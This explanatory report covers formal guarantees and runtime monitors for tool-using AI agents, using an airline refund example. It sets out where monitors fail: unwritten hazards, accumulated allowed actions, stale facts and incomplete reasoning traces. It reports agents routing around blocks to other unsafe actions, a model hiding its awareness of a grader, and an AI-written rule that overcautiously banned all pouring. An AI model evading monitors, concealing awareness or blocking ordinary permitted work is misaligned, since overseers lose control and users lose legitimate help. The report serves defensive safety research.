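In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues argued that powerful AI systems should come with safety guarantees. Their approach uses a world model, which describes how the AI affects its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that other people can check.

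The main argument for proving properties of an agent before it runs is that testing has limits. Very rare failures take too many runs to rule out, and an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. A proof that covers every action an agent could take doesn't depend on how the agent behaved in tests, and it still holds if the agent becomes more capable. Engineers already expect quantitative safety evidence for aircraft and nuclear plants.

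The main objection is that nobody can write a complete world model or specification. The airline can't predict everything customers will do or list every way to treat them badly. A capable agent might also find a harmful action that satisfies the specification, such as paying €240 twice. A proof based on an incomplete specification could even make people less careful if they trust it more than they would trust a test.

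One reply is that a world model doesn't have to be complete if it is cautious. The proof about the refund limit needs no theory of customers, because it allows for anything they might write. This works well for limits on what an agent can do, but badly for a promise such as "no customer misses a connection because of the agent's advice", since a model that allows for any delay at any airport would rule out almost all advice.

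Another reply is to accept an imperfect world model and measure its error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that can be formally analysed, and cites work in which researchers could measure the error. If a model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most ε at every step, its probability for any event over T steps is wrong by at most Tε. With ε = 0.001 and 50 steps, the error is at most 5 percentage points, so if the model forecasts 5% forbidden refunds, the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. But the bound ε has to hold in every state the agent might reach, and the airline can measure the error only in situations it has seen.

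Progress since 2024 has mostly been in reducing the labour of writing formal models and proofs, which Moon and Varshney credit Dalrymple and colleagues with identifying as a major obstacle. AI models now do much of that work, which makes proofs about tools and permissions practical for many more organisations. People still have to decide which specification to write, and there has been much less progress in showing how customers, or the rest of the world, will respond to an agent.

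The airline can still use proofs for more of its decisions by having the agent collect the facts of a case and letting ordinary code decide whether a refund is due. Engineers could then prove that the code applies the written rules correctly to whatever facts it receives. The proof would not establish whether the agent recorded the ill customer's case correctly or whether the rules should have made an exception for her.

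## What can be guaranteed by checking actions as they happen?

A runtime monitor checks each action an agent proposes during a run and can block it. An airline could use one to enforce its refund rules in every conversation without knowing what its agent is likely to do. The guarantee covers only the rules somebody has written and depends on the monitor having correct information.

### From proposal to decision

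Suppose the agent proposes to refund the ill customer's €240 before it has confirmed her identity. The monitor handles the proposal in four steps:

1. Intercept the call before the refund tool runs.
2. Project the next state, which here is a booking with €240 refunded and no confirmed identity.
3. Check the projected state against the rules.
4. If the rules allow it, run the tool and save the new state. Otherwise, discard the projection and tell the agent why.

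The agent can then ask for the customer's details and try again. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) write the projection as s′ = Δ(s, t), where s is the current state and t is the proposed tool call. The state must include everything from earlier in the run that the rules depend on.

In words, the rule is "Never refund a booking unless the customer's identity has been confirmed for that booking earlier in the conversation." Temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic, expresses it as

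□ ∀b [refund(b) → ◆ confirmed(b)]

Here □ means "at every moment", ∀b means "for every booking b", the arrow means "implies", and ◆ means "at some earlier moment". Because b appears on both sides of the arrow, confirming a customer's identity for one booking doesn't permit a refund on another. Engineers can also add a time limit. With ◆[0, 30 minutes], the monitor would allow a refund ten minutes after the identity check but block one an hour after.

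### Why the guarantee does not depend on the policy

If a run starts in an allowed state and the monitor lets through only actions that lead to allowed states, the run can never reach a forbidden one. This is true for any policy π, so the guarantee still holds after the model is updated. It depends on every refund passing through the monitor, and on the monitor's projections and record of the state being correct. Engineers can prove in advance that the monitor's code is correct, as they can for a refund tool.

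A monitor can only enforce a rule if every violation happens at an identifiable moment and can't be repaired afterwards. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties, and *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) notes that these are the properties enforcement monitors recognise. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is not a safety property, because an agent that hasn't paid yet could still pay later. A seven-day deadline would create an identifiable moment of failure, but the monitor can't make the agent pay by blocking its actions. It would have to issue the refund itself or alert a person.

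### Results for rule-based monitors

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules. Each rule names an event, the conditions to check when it occurs, and a response. The response can be to stop the agent, ask a person, run a prepared action or have the model re-examine its plan. The checks took a few milliseconds, in runs that averaged 10 to 25 seconds.

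In simulated household tasks, an unmonitored agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as those likely to cause breakages. With the rules in place, it carried out none in any of the ten categories. Its success rate on harmless tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The paper reports that the rules caught over 90% of a coding agent's risky programs. In its detailed counts, the rules flagged 333 of 422 programs, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's programs turned out not to contain the fault in question. The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

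People wrote these rules from descriptions of the dangers in each benchmark, so the results show that rules can stop dangers somebody has anticipated. When OpenAI's model o1 wrote the rules, it turned a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested monitoring on τ²-bench's airline tasks, where the tools carry out any well-formed request even if the airline's written rules forbid it. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. Four fixed checks before each change raised the agent's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the experiment gave almost the same gain. The agent's pass^5, the chance of success in all five runs, rose from 8% to 26%. The checks helped because an agent that is told its action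 is forbidden can still find the right one. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers did not repeat that experiment.

A check that stopped forbidden cancellations was right all 161 times it blocked an action, while one for baggage was right only 2 times out of 42. The paper attributes almost all of the improvement to the cancellation check. This is uncertain because removing that check from a larger set of five lowered success by only 2 points. Removing any of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points, although differences this small could be due to chance.

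### How often rules fire on harmless runs

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing monitor for temporal logic. Each of their five general rules required approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, paying, sending data out or changing a device's settings.

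The main results come from runs recorded for two security benchmarks. In AgentDojo, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look ordinary individually but are harmful in combination.

| Recorded runs | Runs in which a rule fired |
|---|---|
| STAC attack chains | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
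| Harmless AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

The last figure is uncertain because the sample is small (95% interval 22% to 38%), but it is still far too high for a monitor that blocks actions automatically. If one conversation in 1,000 were an attack and these rates held, only about one alarm in 420 would indicate a real attack. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules fired on 79% of harmless runs.

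Most of these false alarms arose because the recordings contain no approvals. An AgentDojo user writes one message and cannot approve anything afterwards, so a rule that requires approval before payment fires on every payment. By contrast, in airline runs from the original τ-bench, customers gave explicit permission before a change in 58% of runs with one model and 46.5% with another. The same rules would probably be more selective there, but those recordings contain no attacks to test them on.

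More specific rules also reduced false alarms. When the payment rule fired only for recipients not in the account's earlier records, alarms on harmless banking runs fell from 11 of 25 to 6 of 25, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79% to 70%.

In 52% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful step, and in another 18% it fired at that step. A live monitor could have intervened in both cases. But the researchers did not run any agents, so the study doesn't show what the agents would have done after being blocked.

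### When the facts are uncertain

So far, we have assumed that the monitor has a definite true or false value for each condition. Often it has only a probability, such as a classifier's estimate that a message contains confidential information. The simplest solution is to treat probabilities above 0.5 as true and those below as false, but this discards information that the monitor may need later.

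In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an employee gives an agent unreleased revenue figures in one message and asks for a press release in the next. The agent then proposes sending text based on both messages to an outside service, which is forbidden if either message is confidential. The classifier gives the first message a 0.45 probability of being confidential and the second 0.25. Both are below 0.5, so the simple monitor allows the action.

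To find the combined risk, let a be the probability that both messages are confidential, b that only the first is, c that only the second is, and d that neither is. None of these can be negative, and

- a + b = 0.45
- a + c = 0.25
- a + b + c + d = 1

The risk is a + b + c, which equals 0.70 − a. If the messages are independent, a is 0.45 × 0.25, or about 0.11, and the risk is about 0.59. If they are never both confidential, a is 0 and the risk is 0.70. If the second is confidential only when the first is too, a is 0.25 and the risk is 0.45.

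Because the monitor cannot determine which case applies, it uses the highest figure, 0.70, and blocks the action. This bound is sound as long as the classifier's probabilities are right. However, the monitor will sometimes block an action whose true risk is below the threshold.

Finding the largest possible value of a sum under conditions like these is called a linear program. Solko-Breslin and colleagues build one for the agent's whole run:

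1. Give each starting fact a range of probabilities. These can come from a classifier, or from tests of a tool with a Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure rate.
2. Describe how each action passes facts on. For example, a merged file is sensitive if either part was, and a redacted file is sensitive if the original was and the redaction failed.
3. Assign an unknown probability to every combination of true and false facts, with zero for combinations that contradict step 2.
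4. Find the highest total probability of the forbidden combinations.

The program doesn't assume that failures are independent, since that assumption can make a run look much safer than it is. Suppose a redaction tool fails on 10% of files, and an agent runs it twice on the same file. If the failures were independent, both runs would fail only 1% of the time. But if the tool misses the same account number each time, the risk is still 10%.

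The difficulty is that n facts have 2ⁿ combinations, so 30 facts already give more than a billion unknowns. The faster version keeps only the probability that each fact is true and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. For 30 facts, this leaves 496 numbers, arranged in a matrix. The matrix must be positive semidefinite, which means that no weighted sum of the facts has a negative average square. The resulting problem is called a semidefinite program, and standard software can solve it in a time that grows much more slowly with n.

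This shortcut is sound because every real probability distribution that satisfies the linear program produces a matrix that meets the new conditions. The faster search therefore covers every real possibility, plus some impossible ones, so its result R′ is at least as large as the exact maximum R*. If R′ is below the threshold, the true risk is too.

On recorded runs from two benchmarks of tool-using agents, the faster version blocked everything that the exact program would have blocked, as the proof requires. The exact program would also have made at least 98% of the faster version's blocks. The faster version averaged 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per run, while Praline, an earlier tool that also gives sound bounds, took 1 second on one benchmark and 7 on the other.

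In one comparison, a method that assumed independence did worse, catching only 60% of the runs it should have blocked. But it also picked each probability at random from its range. When it used the top of each range instead, it caught 96%, so most of the gap came from the random picks rather than from assuming independence.

The researchers generated the starting probabilities at random, left out the most complex runs, and compared every method with the exact program. The results therefore show that the shortcut is accurate, but not how many real leaks it would prevent. On long runs that merge many uncertain facts, the bound can rise towards 1, and the monitor would block almost everything. The bound also assumes that an attacker can't make the classifier or the redaction tool fail more often than it did in testing.

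### Predicting a violation before it happens

Blocking a forbidden action can be too late. For example, a monitor for a self-driving car is little use if it responds only when the car can no longer stop. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that estimates the risk earlier. It represents each state as a few yes-or-no facts, counts how often recorded runs moved from one state to another, and builds a Markov model from the counts. During a new run, it calculates the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if this falls below a threshold.

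Suppose the airline's agent has just refused a refund. In recorded runs, the next step ended the conversation safely 80% of the time, led to a forbidden refund 10% of the time, and left the agent in the same state 10% of the time. The chance x of an eventual forbidden refund satisfies

x = 0.1 + 0.1x

so x is about 11%, and the chance of staying safe is 89%. If the airline required 95%, the monitor would remind the agent of the refund rule before it proposed anything.

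In simulated household tasks, prompting the agent again when the risk rose reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as it did without a monitor. Halting the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was prompted again. In simulated driving, the longest advance warning of a violation was 16 seconds, at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

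Unlike a fixed rule, this kind of monitor depends on the agent's policy. If an update makes the agent twice as likely to give in after a refusal, the old counts will understate the risk. The airline could use the learned model for early warnings and keep a fixed rule to block the refund.

The AgentGuard system also checks agents while they run, according to *Beyond Component Testing* (2026). The paper finds that most work on monitoring describes separate safeguards without connecting them to an organisation's requirements, simulations and audit records.

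### Reading the agent's reasoning

A monitor can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts, access to the reasoning helped only a little on average but a lot with concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect from the reply alone. They graded finished chatbot replies rather than live actions, so their results don't show how many violations a monitor would stop.

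Written reasoning can also leave things out. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader but never mentioned it. A monitor that reads reasoning can provide useful warnings, but nobody can derive a sound bound from it without knowing how often the reasoning omits something important.

### Out-of-date facts and missing rules

A monitor can apply the right rule to facts that are no longer true. Suppose the agent looks up a booking, and a member of staff changes it before the agent issues a refund. The refund is still fine if the change was a meal request, but if the staff member has already refunded the booking, the agent would pay a second time.

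Zheng and colleagues compared ways of handling such changes across sixteen operations on computer systems, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. One check blocked the action if anything in the system had changed, so it also blocked every action where the change was harmless. A second check looked only for changes to the relevant record, and blocked 80% of the actions where the change was harmless. A third tested the safety conditions themselves, in the same database operation as the action, and blocked none of those actions.

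All three stopped every action that broke a listed condition. Testing the conditions first and acting in a separate operation was much worse. When the researchers timed the change to fall between the test and the action, 45.5% of all trials ended in an unsafe action.

Even the best check failed on all five hazards the researchers added that its listed conditions didn't cover. The airline has the same problem with any danger that nobody has written a rule for.

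Harm can also build up from actions that are each allowed. Suppose the agent may give any customer a €20 voucher, and it gives vouchers to 10,000 people who had no complaint. The airline loses €200,000, although no single voucher breaks a rule. A limit on the daily total would prevent this, but somebody has to think of setting one, and the monitor has to keep count across conversations. A review by Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of current monitors cover only single steps or short sequences.

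Other harm lies in the meaning of a message, which rules about the order and type of actions can't detect. For example, a monitor on the refund tool won't detect it if the agent wrongly tells a customer that she has no right to a refund. Kekatos and colleagues put about 29% of the STAC cases in this group. They also replayed a third benchmark, R-Judge, in which most of the unsafe records are of this kind. The rules flagged only 24% of its unsafe records, and also flagged 16% of its safe ones.

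### The cost of blocking useful work

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, used a language model to review each proposed action in τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. They report that it intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. Dantas and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block.

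However, the agents did no better without the reviewer. They safely completed between 0% and 2.6% of tasks unmonitored, depending on the model and the type of task, and between 0% and 4.7% with a reviewer that had the written rules. Both agents used small open models, which rarely followed all the rules. The 94% is also hard to reconcile with a later audit, which found made-up identifiers in 93.7% of the same model's retail conversations. The reviewer and the audit probably counted different violations. The clearest drawback was the extra computing, as the monitored agents processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

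Fixed checks avoid most of that cost, but an airline still has to decide how much risk should trigger a block. Suppose it costs €10 of staff time to block a proper refund and €240 to let a wrongful one through. If p is the probability that a refund is wrongful, blocking is cheaper when

p × 240 > (1 − p) × 10

which is when p is above 4%. If a wrong seat change costs only €5 to reverse, and blocking a proper one still costs €10, the threshold is 67%. A single threshold of 50% for every action would therefore be too lenient for refunds and too strict for seat changes.

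The airline could send doubtful cases to its staff instead of blocking them. But Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests tire of them and may approve them without reading them carefully.

Some blocks stop the forbidden action but achieve nothing else. In one airline task that Reddy and colleagues tested, the agent kept hitting the same block and failed in all five runs. After a second block in the same conversation, the airline should probably transfer the customer to a person.
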